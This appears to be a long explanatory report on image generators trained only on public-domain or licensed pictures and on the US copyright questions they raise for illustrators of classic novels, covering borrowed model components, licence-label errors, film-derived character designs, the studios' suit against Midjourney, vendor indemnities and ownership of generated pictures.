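Spawning began testing the partly trained Public Diffusion model with a few artists in mid-December 2024. Its training captions included details that most developers leave out, namely the camera settings recorded in photographs, such as the lens and aperture, and the medium, such as oil, watercolour or digital photograph. Nick Padgett, who worked on the training, said these captions made the model follow requests for a medium more closely than some leading generators did. Meyer said it could perform as well as any model on subjects it had been trained on.

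The best outside account is by Eryk Salvaggio, an artist who had discussed the project with Meyer for months but took no money for it. In Cybernetic Forests' *Are Other AIs Possible?*, he writes that the pictures had a different texture from those of other models and lacked their usual sheen, which he attributes to all the paper and paint in the training data. The program showed a similar picture from the archive next to each one it made. *Einstein Gazing at the Water*, from February 2025, presents a series that Salvaggio made with the model from scans of marbled book covers, damaged prints and visual static. He was surprised by how rich the pictures looked, but they are abstract images of pollen, so they don't show whether the model could draw a face or two people in a room.

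Meyer had said that Spawning aimed to release the model for anyone to download in 2025, but it doesn't appear to have done so. In June 2026 Spawning's page on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, listed five datasets and no models, and the most recent dataset update was in July 2025. The website of its opt-out list was under maintenance in spring 2026, according to the catalogue entry *Spawning Do Not Train Registry*. *Mat Dryhurst*, a 2026 University of Oxford biography of one of the founders, describes Spawning as an organisation that "attempted to build" a permissions system for AI.

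Spawning doesn't seem to have explained publicly why the model never came out, so this shouldn't count as proof that public-domain pictures were inadequate. The problem may have been money. Tess.Design, a comparable business that paid artists a 50% royalty whenever somebody used a model in their style, opened in May 2024 and closed in January 2026, according to its *Learnings from Paying Artists Royalties for AI-Generated Art*.

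### Mitsua and the newer licensed models

A Japanese project has gone further than Spawning in avoiding other people's data. It makes image generators for Elan Mitsua, a virtual performer, and has released at least three. The earliest had limited visual quality (PromptLayer's *mitsua-diffusion-cc0*). Its successor, Mitsua Diffusion One, was trained on about 11 million pictures, most of them public domain or CC0 and the rest used with permission (PromptLayer's *mitsua-diffusion-one*). When it came out in March 2023, Willison noted that the pictures seemed to come mainly from museums such as the Metropolitan Museum of Art (*mitsua-diffusion-one*).

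The third model, Mitsua Likes, was also trained on pictures that artists volunteered. Automaton, a games news site, reports that the model was trained on over 58,000 images. That figure probably covers only part of the data, because the model's Hugging Face page lists about 3 million public-domain pictures from Wikimedia Commons and another 440,000 from art museums. Automaton also says that each generated image comes with credits to the people whose pictures were used in training. This partly provides the credit that open licences require, although a general list of sources can't show whose work influenced a particular picture.

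*Mitsua Likes*, the makers' page for the model, describes it as poor at almost all modern concepts and weak on complex prompts, but good at simple anime-style portraits and landscapes. The page also lists a licence whose name ends in "by-nc", which usually means that users must give credit and may not use the work commercially, so a publisher that sells books would probably need separate permission.

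Paid licensing has produced larger models. Freepik trained F Lite on its own stock pictures and released it in April 2025. The model has 10 billion weights and took two months to train on 64 processors. Freepik says it is strongest in illustration and vector graphics, the most common styles in its library, and weaker on fine textures and complicated scenes. A second version aims for richer textures but needs longer prompts and produces more malformed pictures, according to Neowin's *Freepik drops F Lite, an AI image generator*. Running F Lite at home requires a graphics card with at least 24 gigabytes of memory, the same amount as the card Mahlow and colleagues used for their Brazilian novels.

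Several companies have followed with models for commercial customers, but there are few test results for ranking them. Bria, the maker of Fibo, markets its models as trained on licensed pictures. PromptLayer's *commonart beta* describes a Japanese and English model for illustration and manga that uses only properly licensed data. In October 2026 the design company Canva released a generator trained on design templates, not photographs, which suits posters and presentations better than realistic scenes (gen-ai.news' *Canva Releases AI Image Generator That Wasn't Trained on Photographs* (2026)). These makers say fairly consistently that a restricted model draws well what its collection contains in quantity, and has more trouble with scenes that combine many things.

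### Borrowed parts

A developer may say that a model learned only from free pictures when only its main network did. Most of these generators also use parts that somebody else trained on scraped data:

| Model | What its makers borrowed |
|---|---|
| CommonCanvas | Captions from BLIP-2, text encoder from OpenCLIP |
| Mitsua Diffusion CC0 | Text encoder and image compressor from Stable Diffusion 2.1 |
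| Mitsua Diffusion One | Text encoder from OpenCLIP |
| Public Diffusion | At least the captions, from Florence-2 |
| Mitsua Likes | Nothing, according to its makers |

OpenCLIP's developers trained its text encoder on pictures and captions from LAION, together with a second network that reads pictures. Mitsua Diffusion One uses the same version as Stable Diffusion 2.1, according to DataSnake, a user who repackaged the model. Training takes a batch of pairs and, for each picture $i$, tries to make the following quantity small:

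$$-\log \frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between picture $i$ and caption $j$, and $\tau$ is a number that sets how sharply the network has to separate right captions from wrong ones. The encoder therefore learns which words tend to go with similar pictures on the web. It can't draw, and the new generator is never trained on the scraped pictures. But some of the generator's associations with the word "surf", or with a living illustrator's name, may come from pictures used without their owners' permission.

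The captions transfer less from the scraped pictures. Gokaslan and colleagues point out that BLIP-2 passes on only short descriptions, which copyright often doesn't protect, and they leave the finer legal questions to experts. The image compressor affects lines and textures but doesn't determine what the picture shows. Its developers train it to shrink a picture and rebuild it with as little error as possible, so its decoder has learned from scraped pictures how to render details such as hair or cloth.

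None of these parts is likely to put a recognisable copy of someone's drawing on the page, so a publisher who only wants to avoid lawsuits may reasonably ignore them. But a publisher can't ignore them if it promises readers that no artist's work was used without consent. Fairly Trained, which checks every component, has certified Mitsua Likes.

Mitsua's makers avoided components trained by others, so they had to train their own text encoder. Most of its data came from Wikimedia Commons, Wikidata and Wikipedia, according to ELAN MITSUA Project's *Mitsua Japanese CLIP ViT-B-16*. An encoder trained on fewer captions can handle fewer words and combinations of words, which is probably one reason Mitsua Likes does poorly on complex prompts. More public-domain pictures alone might not fix the problem, because it lies as much in the text encoder as in the image generator.

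Spawning relied on outside models even to choose the pictures for Public Domain 12M. It used OpenAI's CLIP, whose training data OpenAI never published, to help find scans of text and score the pictures' appearance, and it used a filter from LAION to find nudity. These tools influenced which pictures were included but added none of their own training data to the dataset.

### Mistakes in the labels

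Even a developer who borrows nothing has to rely on millions of licence labels. Some are wrong because the person who applied them didn't own the rights. Gokaslan and colleagues' example is a picture of Snoopy from Wikipedia with a Creative Commons licence. Whoever posted it could license their own picture, but not Charles Schulz's character, which is still under copyright. A photograph of a modern sculpture or a film poster has the same problem.

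Museums and libraries that put old photographs on Flickr often mark them "no known copyright restrictions", which means only that nobody has found an owner. Meyer and colleagues report that Megalith-10M, another collection for training image generators, accepts such pictures, while Public Domain 12M doesn't.

Other public-domain labels are correct in one country but not in another, such as an American museum's label on Shepard's drawings for *Winnie-the-Pooh*. Wikimedia Commons reduces this risk by requiring files to be free both in the United States and in the country where they first appeared. Many museums check only their own country's law.

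A photographer or museum may claim rights in a photograph of an old painting. In *Bridgeman Art Library v. Corel* (1999), a federal court in New York held that an exact photograph of a public-domain painting isn't original enough for copyright. The EU now has a similar rule. But someone who photographs a sculpture or a dress chooses the angle and the light, and usually owns the copyright in the photograph. A museum's "public domain" label may apply to an 1890 dress but not to a 2015 photograph of it. This could matter to an illustrator of old novels, since museum photographs are some of the best sources for period clothes.

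Museums may also make claims that have nothing to do with copyright. In Italy, a museum can charge for commercial reproductions of works in its collection, however old. A Venice court applied that law in 2022 against the German company Ravensburger, which had printed Leonardo's *Vitruvian Man* on a jigsaw puzzle. A Stuttgart court later held that the Italian law does not apply outside Italy. Spawning removed Wikimedia pictures whose tags mentioned such restrictions.

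None of these errors is likely to ruin a collection. If 1 label in 1,000 were wrong, about 12,400 pictures in Public Domain 12M would be under copyright somewhere, and each would have little effect on a finished model. The developer would still have copied those pictures without permission, but it would face 12,400 possible claims instead of billions and could show that it had tried to exclude copyrighted pictures.

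### What old pictures lack, and what they suit

A collection that consists mainly of museum and library pictures has little from after about 1930. A model trained on it will have had few or no examples of smartphones, televisions, jeans or jet aircraft, few of modern streets at night, and almost none of pop art or anime. It will also have had few examples of ordinary life in Brazil, because digitised collections have a Western bias. Public Domain 12M includes recent photographs from iNaturalist, but they show animals and plants, not people.

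These gaps matter little for a novel like *Dom Casmurro*, whose clothes and carriages are common in old pictures. Old collections also contain many wood engravings, etchings and watercolours of the kind publishers once used in such books. The Public Domain Image Archive, a free hand-picked collection, has 11,373 pictures, including W. W. Denslow's drawings for *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* (1900) (Public Domain Image Archive, *Untitled Image by W. W. Denslow from The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*). A general-purpose model is trained on such pictures too, but they are mixed with billions of recent photographs, and the model is more likely to give a heroine of 1857 a modern face and make-up.

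Style is the easier part, though. *Haru no Sumi* is a small experimental model that learned from Japanese prints without captions. It reliably reproduces the colours, the aged paper and the brushwork, but the pictures as a whole are uneven. An illustration also has to show who is doing what to whom, and this is where the makers of Mitsua Likes and F Lite report difficulty. Some of the scenes that Mahlow and colleagues tried would probably go well with a public-domain model and others badly:

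| Scene | What old pictures offer | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Capitu's face, *Dom Casmurro* | Very many painted and photographed portraits | A wave inside an iris, which no old portrait shows |
| Seixas's bedroom, *Senhora* | Period furniture, umbrellas and walking sticks | A long list of objects in one prompt |
| A man kneeling at a woman's feet | Many sentimental engravings of proposals | Getting the right person to kneel |
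| The dry backlands, *Os Sertões* | Recent plant photographs from iNaturalist | Captions that don't name the place |

The difficulty with captions also affects the other scenes. A model generated Spawning's captions from the pictures alone, so a print of Rio de Janeiro may be captioned "a street with people and a horse-drawn carriage". A user who asks for Rio in 1857 may get a street that could be in Paris or Boston. The museums' own records often name the place and year, but Spawning left them out because some museums put a stricter licence on the records than on the pictures. For illustrating Brazilian novels, better captions from records that are free to use could therefore improve a model more than another few million pictures would.

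A developer could also train an existing model further on pictures of Rio. Jean-Baptiste Debret and Johann Moritz Rugendas together published roughly 250 plates of Brazil in the 1820s and 1830s, all now out of copyright. That is less than half of the 600 that Meyer thinks a model needs for a new subject, and the plates show the city a generation before Capitu's time. Photographs by Marc Ferrez, who worked in Rio from the 1860s and died in 1923, would help fill the gap with streets and shorelines that Machado knew.

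An illustrator can make up for weak composition with her own sketch or a pose guide. A pose guide made for Stable Diffusion won't normally work with a different model, so somebody would have to train a new one on pictures in which another program has marked the poses. That program also learned from photographs, and a publisher that cares about provenance would have to ask where those photographs came from.

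## What the training data changes for the illustrator

An illustrator who uses a model trained only on public-domain works still has to check the pictures it produces. Most famous old novels have film versions that are still under copyright, and people's idea of a character often comes from the film. A picture that resembles the film too closely can infringe its copyright even if the novel and every training picture were free to use.

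### What the book supplies and what a film adds

L. Frank Baum published *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* in 1900, and anyone may now illustrate it. The law professor Picker (2011) notes that Baum's Dorothy gets home with silver shoes and that the ruby slippers come from the 1939 film. The film's US copyright lasts until the end of 2034. When Disney made *Return to Oz* in 1985, it could use Baum's story for free but paid MGM for the slippers.

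*Warner Bros. Entertainment, Inc. v. X One X Productions* (Gruender, 2011), a federal appeals court opinion, explains how to separate the two. AVELA, a licensing business, took pictures of Dorothy and her companions from old posters and lobby cards and licensed them for shirts, lunch boxes and figurines. Warner Bros., which owns the film *The Wizard of Oz*, sued. The court held that the posters were in the public domain because the studio had distributed them without the copyright notice that the law then required.

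The judge accepted that anyone may make new works from public-domain material, but wrote that this freedom "ends where the resulting derivative work comes into conflict with a valid copyright". He reasoned in three steps:

1. The film's copyright covers only what the film added to the novel. In practice that is almost everything a viewer sees, because prose leaves so much to the imagination. The opinion borrows an example from an earlier case: Dashiell Hammett describes Sam Spade's face feature by feature and readers still hardly know what he looked like, but everyone knows what Humphrey Bogart looked like.
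2. The posters put only their exact pictures into the public domain. Artists had coloured black-and-white photographs by hand, so Dorothy sometimes wears a red dress and black slippers, and the Lion ranges from light yellow to dark brown. The judge found no consistent look that could have become free.
3. Each product had to stay within the free material. Printing one poster image on a lunch box was lawful. Putting Judy Garland next to the words "There's no place like home" infringed the film's copyright, as did combining pictures from two posters or turning a flat image into a statuette.

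After years of dispute, the same appeals court upheld a $2.57 million award to Warner Bros., according to Loeb & Loeb's *Warner Bros. Entertainment, Inc. v. X One X Productions* (2016).

Public Knowledge, a group that campaigns for looser copyright rules, complained that the 2011 ruling drastically narrowed the public domain. The complaint has some force, since Baum's version of the phrase and the picture of Garland were each free to use separately. This part of the ruling matters most for image generators. Wikimedia Commons, one of Spawning's sources, has publicity stills from the film, and a developer may lawfully train on them. But the court allowed only reprints, and a generator normally makes a new picture. A public-domain-only model could therefore produce an infringing Dorothy even if every label in its training data were correct.

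The same method works for other novels:

| Story | Free to use | Added by the film | US copyright in the film ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* (1900) | Silver shoes, a blue-and-white gingham dress, a road of yellow brick | Ruby slippers, a green-skinned witch, Garland's Dorothy | End of 2034 |
| *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* (1865) | A grinning Cheshire Cat, and Tenniel's drawings of the Cat and Alice | A pink-and-purple Cat, a talking doorknob, Disney's Alice | End of 2046 |
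| *Frankenstein* (1818) | An eight-foot creature with yellow skin, flowing black hair and black lips | A flat head, heavy eyelids, electrodes in the neck | End of 2026 |

An illustrator who gives Dorothy a gingham dress can point to the page where Baum describes it. AVELA couldn't do the same because it found no passage in the books that anticipated how the actors looked or behaved. Drawing red shoes on a girl with Garland's face and hairstyle goes beyond using an idea, though red shoes alone are close to one.

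No US court appears to have ruled on Disney's Alice, but the reasoning should apply to her too. The blue dress is weak evidence of copying Disney, since illustrators had often dressed Alice in blue before Disney's 1951 film. A picture that combines the face Disney gave Alice, the black bow in her hair and a striped pink Cheshire Cat would be hard to explain as based on Carroll's text or Tenniel's illustrations.

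Universal's *Frankenstein* (1931) enters the US public domain on 1 January 2027, according to CBS News' *These notable works are officially in the public domain as 2026 arrives* (2026). From then on, an American publisher of Mary Shelley's novel may use the flat head and the electrodes. *Bride of Frankenstein* (1935), including whatever it added, stays under copyright until the end of 2030. CBS News also reports that the 1930 version of Betty Boop is in the public domain but her modern version isn't, and that trademarks cover the character too.

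A generator asked for Frankenstein's monster will probably blend features from decades of films, comics and Halloween masks, regardless of their dates. The green skin that many people expect is not in Shelley's novel, and Universal's 1931 film, which is black and white, can't show it. An illustrator who wants only the 1931 creature has to check each feature against the film.

Copyright terms also differ by country. Brazil protects films for 70 years after release, so Disney's film of *Alice* has been in the public domain there since 2022, though the artists' separate drawings may be protected for longer. A Brazilian publisher who sold the edition in the United States before 2047 could still infringe Disney's copyright.

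*Dom Casmurro* has newer versions too, including TV Globo's 2008 miniseries *Capitu*. A prompt of only "Capitu" may produce a costume or hairstyle from the series. Machado gives her two thick plaits with the ends tied together and a faded calico dress, so a prompt that describes those details stays closer to the public-domain material. Mahlow and colleagues described her eyes in this way, though for accuracy rather than legal safety.

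### Whose access counts

An owner who can't prove copying directly has to show that the defendant had access to the work, which is easy for a famous film. Gruender cites a James Bond case in which the judge presumed access because the films were so popular. A publisher is unlikely to succeed by claiming that it has never come across *The Wizard of Oz*.

With an image generator, an illustrator can also copy a work they have never seen, because the model may have learned from it. Access to a work is one kind of evidence of copying, but US courts don't appear to have decided whether access through the training data counts against the illustrator. It probably should, since somebody who copies a copy has still copied the original. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2024) also describes the training process as having access to the works in its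 data.

The user's ignorance is no defence. In 1976 a court held that George Harrison's "My Sweet Lord" infringed the song "He's So Fine", although it believed he had copied it subconsciously. The law professor Joseph Fishman applies the same principle to AI in Williamson (2026), *AI and Copyright*. If a business unknowingly generates a jingle that is too similar to a protected song, it may owe less in damages but may still be liable. A judge may lower the usual minimum of $750 per work to $200 if the infringer had no reason to suspect infringement. But that normally isn't possible if the defendant had access to published copies with a copyright notice, and films nearly always carry one.

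So the benefit of a public-domain-only model depends on what the user knew:

| The picture resembles | Model trained on scraped pictures | Public-domain-only model |
|---|---|---|
| Dorothy in the 1939 film | The user knows the film, and the model has probably learned from it | The user still knows the film |
| A little-known illustrator's Capitu | The model may have learned from the drawing | Coincidence is the likeliest explanation, unless the user had seen the drawing |

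In the first row, the restriction does little to defeat a claim of access. A user who types "ruby slippers" has supplied the film's idea, and if she keeps the one picture in 300 that looks most like Garland, her choice is also evidence of copying. The designers of AVELA's figurines started from public-domain photographs but admitted that they wanted customers to recognise the film characters, and the court inferred that they had filled in the missing details from the films. A court could draw the same inference about an editor who prompts for the Dorothy everybody knows.

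The logs that help an illustrator claim authorship can therefore also be evidence against her. The U.S. Copyright Office accepted Keirsey's edit history as evidence that he had made creative choices, and a court could use a similar history as evidence that an illustrator rejected forty pictures because the shoes were not red enough.

The restriction helps much more in the second row. Suppose a picture of Capitu resembles one of Carlos Issa's drawings for the Carambaia edition. If the editor used a model trained on Spawning's collection, she can search the collection and show that the drawing isn't there. She would still have to address the possibility that she had seen Issa's book, which is likely enough for someone who publishes *Dom Casmurro*. Her argument would also be slightly weaker if the model used an existing text encoder trained on scraped pictures.

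A developer that trained on Issa's drawing might argue that its model would have made the same picture without it. Cooper and colleagues think this argument is tempting but wrong. Retraining the model without the drawing may leave photographs or imitations of it in the data. Training also involves chance, so two models trained on the same pictures can give different results for the same prompt. A user whose model was never trained on the drawing avoids this argument, provided the training collection really is clean.

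None of this matters unless the picture takes protected expression. In July 2026 a New York judge dismissed a freelance artist's claims against the publisher Hachette Book Group. The artist had accused Hachette of using AI to make covers for Sandra Brown's novels from his copyrighted artwork, but he had not shown substantial similarity between his art and the covers, according to Law360's *Hachette Gets AI Book Cover IP Claims Tossed, For Now*. The "For Now" suggests the case may continue. But the dismissal shows that an artist can't win just by alleging that a publisher used his work with AI, and most illustrators who recognise only their style in a generated cover would have the same difficulty.

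### How CommonCanvas drew Spider-Man

CommonCanvas, the model that Gokaslan, Cooper and colleagues trained only on Creative Commons photographs, can draw characters that nobody licensed for its use. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay, 2026) shows recognisable pictures of Spider-Man, Mickey Mouse, SpongeBob SquarePants, Darth Vader and Iron Man, made with the large version trained on pictures cleared for commercial use. Some of the prompts were as short as "Iron Man". SpongeBob came out with his yellow skin, two front teeth, white shirt and tie.

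Alkhatib and colleagues write that the training pictures contain "no copyrighted imagery" of the Marvel, Disney and Lucasfilm characters. That is misleading, because they print a training photograph for each character next to the generated pictures. Cooper and colleagues had already explained that Mickey Mouse appeared in the training data only in people's personal photographs, for instance from Disney World. The collection contained no unlicensed copies of Disney's own pictures, but the model was still trained on photographs that show what Mickey looks like.

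As with the Snoopy picture on Wikipedia, the photographer's licence doesn't cover the character. The difference between a film still and a holiday snapshot hardly matters for the question of access, since Disney could use either to argue that the model learned Mickey's appearance from the company's work.

It is less clear how the model connected the characters with their names. BLIP-2, which wrote the training captions, failed to name Snoopy, but it was trained on pictures from the web, so it may have recognised Mickey or Spider-Man. The borrowed text encoder could also have helped, because it had already learned which words go with red and blue superheroes. Neither paper tests these explanations.

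The experiment shows that the model can draw the characters, but not how often it does. Alkhatib and colleagues show two generated pictures per character and don't report how many attempts they made. They also set the guidance weight between 10 and 20, higher than the 5 to 8 commonly used with this design. All of their prompts named the character, and an illustrator who asks only for a Victorian lady on a beach is unlikely to get one of these characters.

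A public-domain-only model should do this less, but its training data may contain the same kind of photograph. A US Army photographer's picture of somebody dressed as Spider-Man at a family day is in the public domain, but the costume design isn't. Spawning's pool also includes CC0 photographs that volunteers uploaded to Wikimedia Commons. But a collection of mainly old art and wildlife probably has far fewer pictures of costumed superheroes than the 600 that Meyer thinks a model needs for a new subject. The version of Mickey Mouse in *Steamboat Willie* (1928) is in the US public domain, so a model may lawfully learn it from the film itself.

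#### Filters

A developer can try to block such characters by rewriting prompts, removing a concept from the trained model or steering the picture away from protected content as it forms (Shi, Liu and colleagues, *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI*, 2026). Cooper and colleagues point out that a filter needs information about what Spider-Man looks like in order to recognise him. A developer who has kept him out of the training data would therefore have to use material depicting him to build the filter, or buy a filter from someone who has done so.

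Filters also can't apply the legal test, because no formula measures substantial similarity. A filter that blocks one drawing of Mickey may let another through, and a stricter one may block lawful parodies and unrelated cartoon mice. Overblocking could be a nuisance for an illustrator of old novels, since a filter for Disney's Alice might also reject a girl in a pinafore based directly on Tenniel's drawings.

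### The studios' case against Midjourney

Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in California in June 2025, and Warner Bros. followed three months later. The studios say Midjourney trained on their films and draws their characters on request. Сизов (2026), in *Midjourney*, gives Bart Simpson and Darth Vader as examples and reports that Midjourney calls the training fair use. The studios' lawyer, David Singer, says they want to stop Midjourney from copying their films and shows, not close its business.

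Much of the dispute in 2026 was over documents. Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use* reports that in June a magistrate judge ordered the studios to hand over some information about their own use of AI but rejected broader requests. Сизов reports that the order covered only AI use that led to images and videos for consumers. In July Midjourney asked the court to lift that limit, arguing that the withheld documents might show the studios doing in private what they are suing over. If the studios train models on other people's unlicensed pictures to make storyboards, Midjourney would use that to argue that such training is normal in the industry.

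Midjourney must also show its training data to the studios' lawyers. Under a procedure the magistrate judge approved on 29 September, it must copy all the pictures and videos used to train versions 4 to 8 of its image model, and its video model, into storage that those lawyers control (PayAuthors, *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image*, 2026). The copy must include captions, and a named person must swear that Midjourney has left nothing out. The two sides share the cost. An illustrator who suspects that a model learned from her drawings could ask a court for a similar copy, but few could pay to store and search it.

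#### What *Cox v. Sony* changes

Midjourney also wants the judge to throw out one of the studios' claims, that it is liable for what its users make. It relies on the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), decided on 25 March. Cox sells internet access. Music companies had sent it 163,148 notices about subscribers who were sharing songs illegally, and a jury ordered it to pay $1 billion for continuing to serve them. The Supreme Court reversed the decision. It held that a company is liable for contributing to its customers' infringement only if it intended its service for that purpose, and that an owner can prove this in two ways:

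- The company induced the infringement, for example by advertising its product as a way to get copyrighted works.
- The company tailored the service to infringement, so that it has no substantial lawful use.

Knowing that some customers infringe is not enough for liability. All nine justices agreed that Cox should win, but two thought the majority had limited liability more than necessary.

An image generator plainly has lawful uses, so the studios probably cannot use the second route. They are relying on the first, and in August they told the court that *Cox* still allows claims about intentionally promoting infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. The result may depend on how Midjourney advertised itself, particularly whether it used the studios' characters to attract subscribers. PayAuthors reported in mid-October that the judge had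 not yet ruled on Midjourney's motion.

Midjourney would remain in the case even if it won that argument, because the studios also accuse it of copying their works itself. The Supreme Court also did not rule in *Cox* on vicarious liability, which applies when a company profits directly from an infringement that it has the right and ability to stop. The lower court had cleared Cox of vicarious liability because its subscribers paid the same flat fee whatever they did online, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026). Midjourney also sells subscriptions, which helps it. But it makes every picture on its own computers and can refuse a prompt, whereas Cox could not see what a subscriber was doing or stop a single download.

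*Cox* is mostly bad news for publishers. The Congressional Research Service expects that copyright owners will find it harder to win lawsuits against companies whose tools other people use to infringe. An owner who can't reach the developer has more reason to sue whoever used the picture. A book publisher is easy to sue because printing and selling copies of an infringing picture are themselves infringing acts, no matter who or what drew it. The publisher also can't defend itself by arguing that the software made all the choices. That argument can defeat its own claim to copyright in the picture, but it doesn't excuse printing another illustrator's version of Dorothy.

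Cooper and colleagues think that a person who generates a picture of Mickey Mouse at home and shows it to nobody is unlikely to be liable. The 299 pictures that an editor rejects are therefore a smaller legal risk than the one she prints.

### Vendors' promises to pay

Some vendors offer an indemnity, a promise to cover customers whom a copyright owner sues over a generated picture. Adobe, Getty Images, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI all announced indemnities in 2023, mostly for business customers. The vendor normally pays for the legal defence and any damages, on conditions that differ from vendor to vendor and change often.

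The indemnity conditions tend to exclude the cases that an illustrator of classics has most reason to fear. OpenAI's early terms, for example, did not cover customers who knew or should have known that a picture was likely to infringe. An editor who printed a picture of Judy Garland's Dorothy would have trouble meeting that condition, because the film is so well known. The indemnity would be more useful if the picture matched an obscure drawing, which is also the case where a model trained only on public-domain works helps most.

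OpenAI's early terms also excluded output that the customer had modified from the indemnity. But the U.S. Copyright Office recognizes an illustrator's rights only in what she adds or arranges. If she painted the garden wall behind Capitu by hand, she could gain a copyright but lose the indemnity. She could try to negotiate an exception, or at least keep the unretouched file to prove that the disputed part came from the vendor's software.

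People who run a free model at home usually have no indemnity. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion XL "as is", so Mahlow and colleagues would have had to pay for their own defence if sued. The makers of public-domain collections don't offer indemnity either. A small publisher may therefore have to choose between a model less likely to infringe and one whose maker can afford to pay if it does. For pictures of 1850s Rio, the model less likely to infringe seems the better choice, because lawsuits are unlikely and famous films are seldom involved. A publisher of *Alice* or *Oz* needs somebody to check the pictures against the films, whichever model it uses.

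### Whether the training data affects ownership

Some people think that a picture from a model trained without permission should not get copyright at all. The closest rule in US law is section 103(a) of the Copyright Act, which denies protection to any part of a work that uses protected material unlawfully. According to the congressional report on the Act, an unauthorised translation of a novel gets no copyright because all of it uses the novel, but an anthology of poems keeps its protection even if the editor had no permission to include one of them. In *Anderson v. Stallone* (1989), a writer who used the *Rocky* characters without permission in a treatment for a sequel got no copyright in any part of the treatment.

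How the rule applies to a generated illustration depends on what is in the picture. If the picture contains Disney's Alice, an illustrator who paints a new dress onto her may own nothing, because the infringement could extend to the whole figure. If the picture resembles no protected work, it contains no unlawful material. The developer may have copied millions of pictures unlawfully during training, but that happened before the illustrator's work existed.

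A rival who had copied her book might still use the rule as a defence, by arguing that every picture from an infringing model is a derivative of the training data. That argument would be weak. According to Cooper and colleagues, courts had rejected the claim up to the time they wrote. The artists suing Stability AI want the court to treat the model itself as an infringing copy, and a win on that point would make the rival's argument more plausible. If the training was fair use, the argument fails anyway, because the developer used nothing unlawfully.

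Under the Copyright Office's approach, the rule also has little effect, because the generated part has no copyright to lose. The dispute would be about what a person added, such as the painted wall or the arrangement of twenty pictures.

The Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers Association (SFWA), an American writers' group, proposed a stricter rule to the Copyright Office. Under the proposal, applicants could include AI-generated material in a registration only if it provably came from licensed training data, according to *Generative AI and Copyrightability*, a post on the SFWA-sponsored blog Writer Beware. The Office concluded that existing law was adequate.

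The proposal would give developers a reason to disclose their training data, since customers who want to register their work would prefer models whose data is known. But it would also require customers to prove something only the developer knows. Mahlow and colleagues could not have met the test, because Stability AI never listed its training pictures. If "licensed" has its usual meaning, a model trained on Tenniel's drawings would also fail, because nobody holds the copyright needed to license them. SFWA presumably didn't intend that, and could fix it by adding public-domain works to the rule.

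The rule would also change little for raw pictures in the United States, where applicants already have to exclude them from copyright registration. It might matter more in China, where the Beijing court gave Li copyright in a prompted portrait without making it depend on how the model was trained.

#### What an artist owns after fine-tuning

Spawning made the most ambitious claim about ownership, that artists who train its public-domain model further on their own work own the result. Spawning's Nick Padgett said the company left out modern styles so that an artist's version would be fully hers, rather than mostly guided by other modern artists.

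Keeping other artists out of the model doesn't by itself make her the owner. Three separate things could count as the result, and she has a different claim to each:

| What she might own | Her claim in the United States |
|---|---|
| The drawings she trained on | Full copyright, as before |
| The add-on, a file of numbers that adjusts the model | Doubtful, since software calculated the numbers, though she can keep the file secret or set terms for its use |
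| A picture that a subscriber makes with it | Only where her own drawing is still recognisable |

The third row follows from the Office's treatment of sketches. But training uses the forty drawings to adjust the numbers in a file, and normally no single drawing appears in the output. The pictures may share her style, which copyright doesn't protect. So if she wants to own the copyright in an illustration of Capitu, sketching it will probably help her more than training a model on her earlier work.

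If an output reproduces one of the illustrator's drawings, she can object to copies of it because she owns the drawing, and the subscriber who generated the picture gets no rights in the parts that came from her. The same would be true if she had trained an add-on for Stable Diffusion XL. The practical advantage of a base model trained on public-domain works is that another artist is much less likely to claim rights in what her subscribers make.
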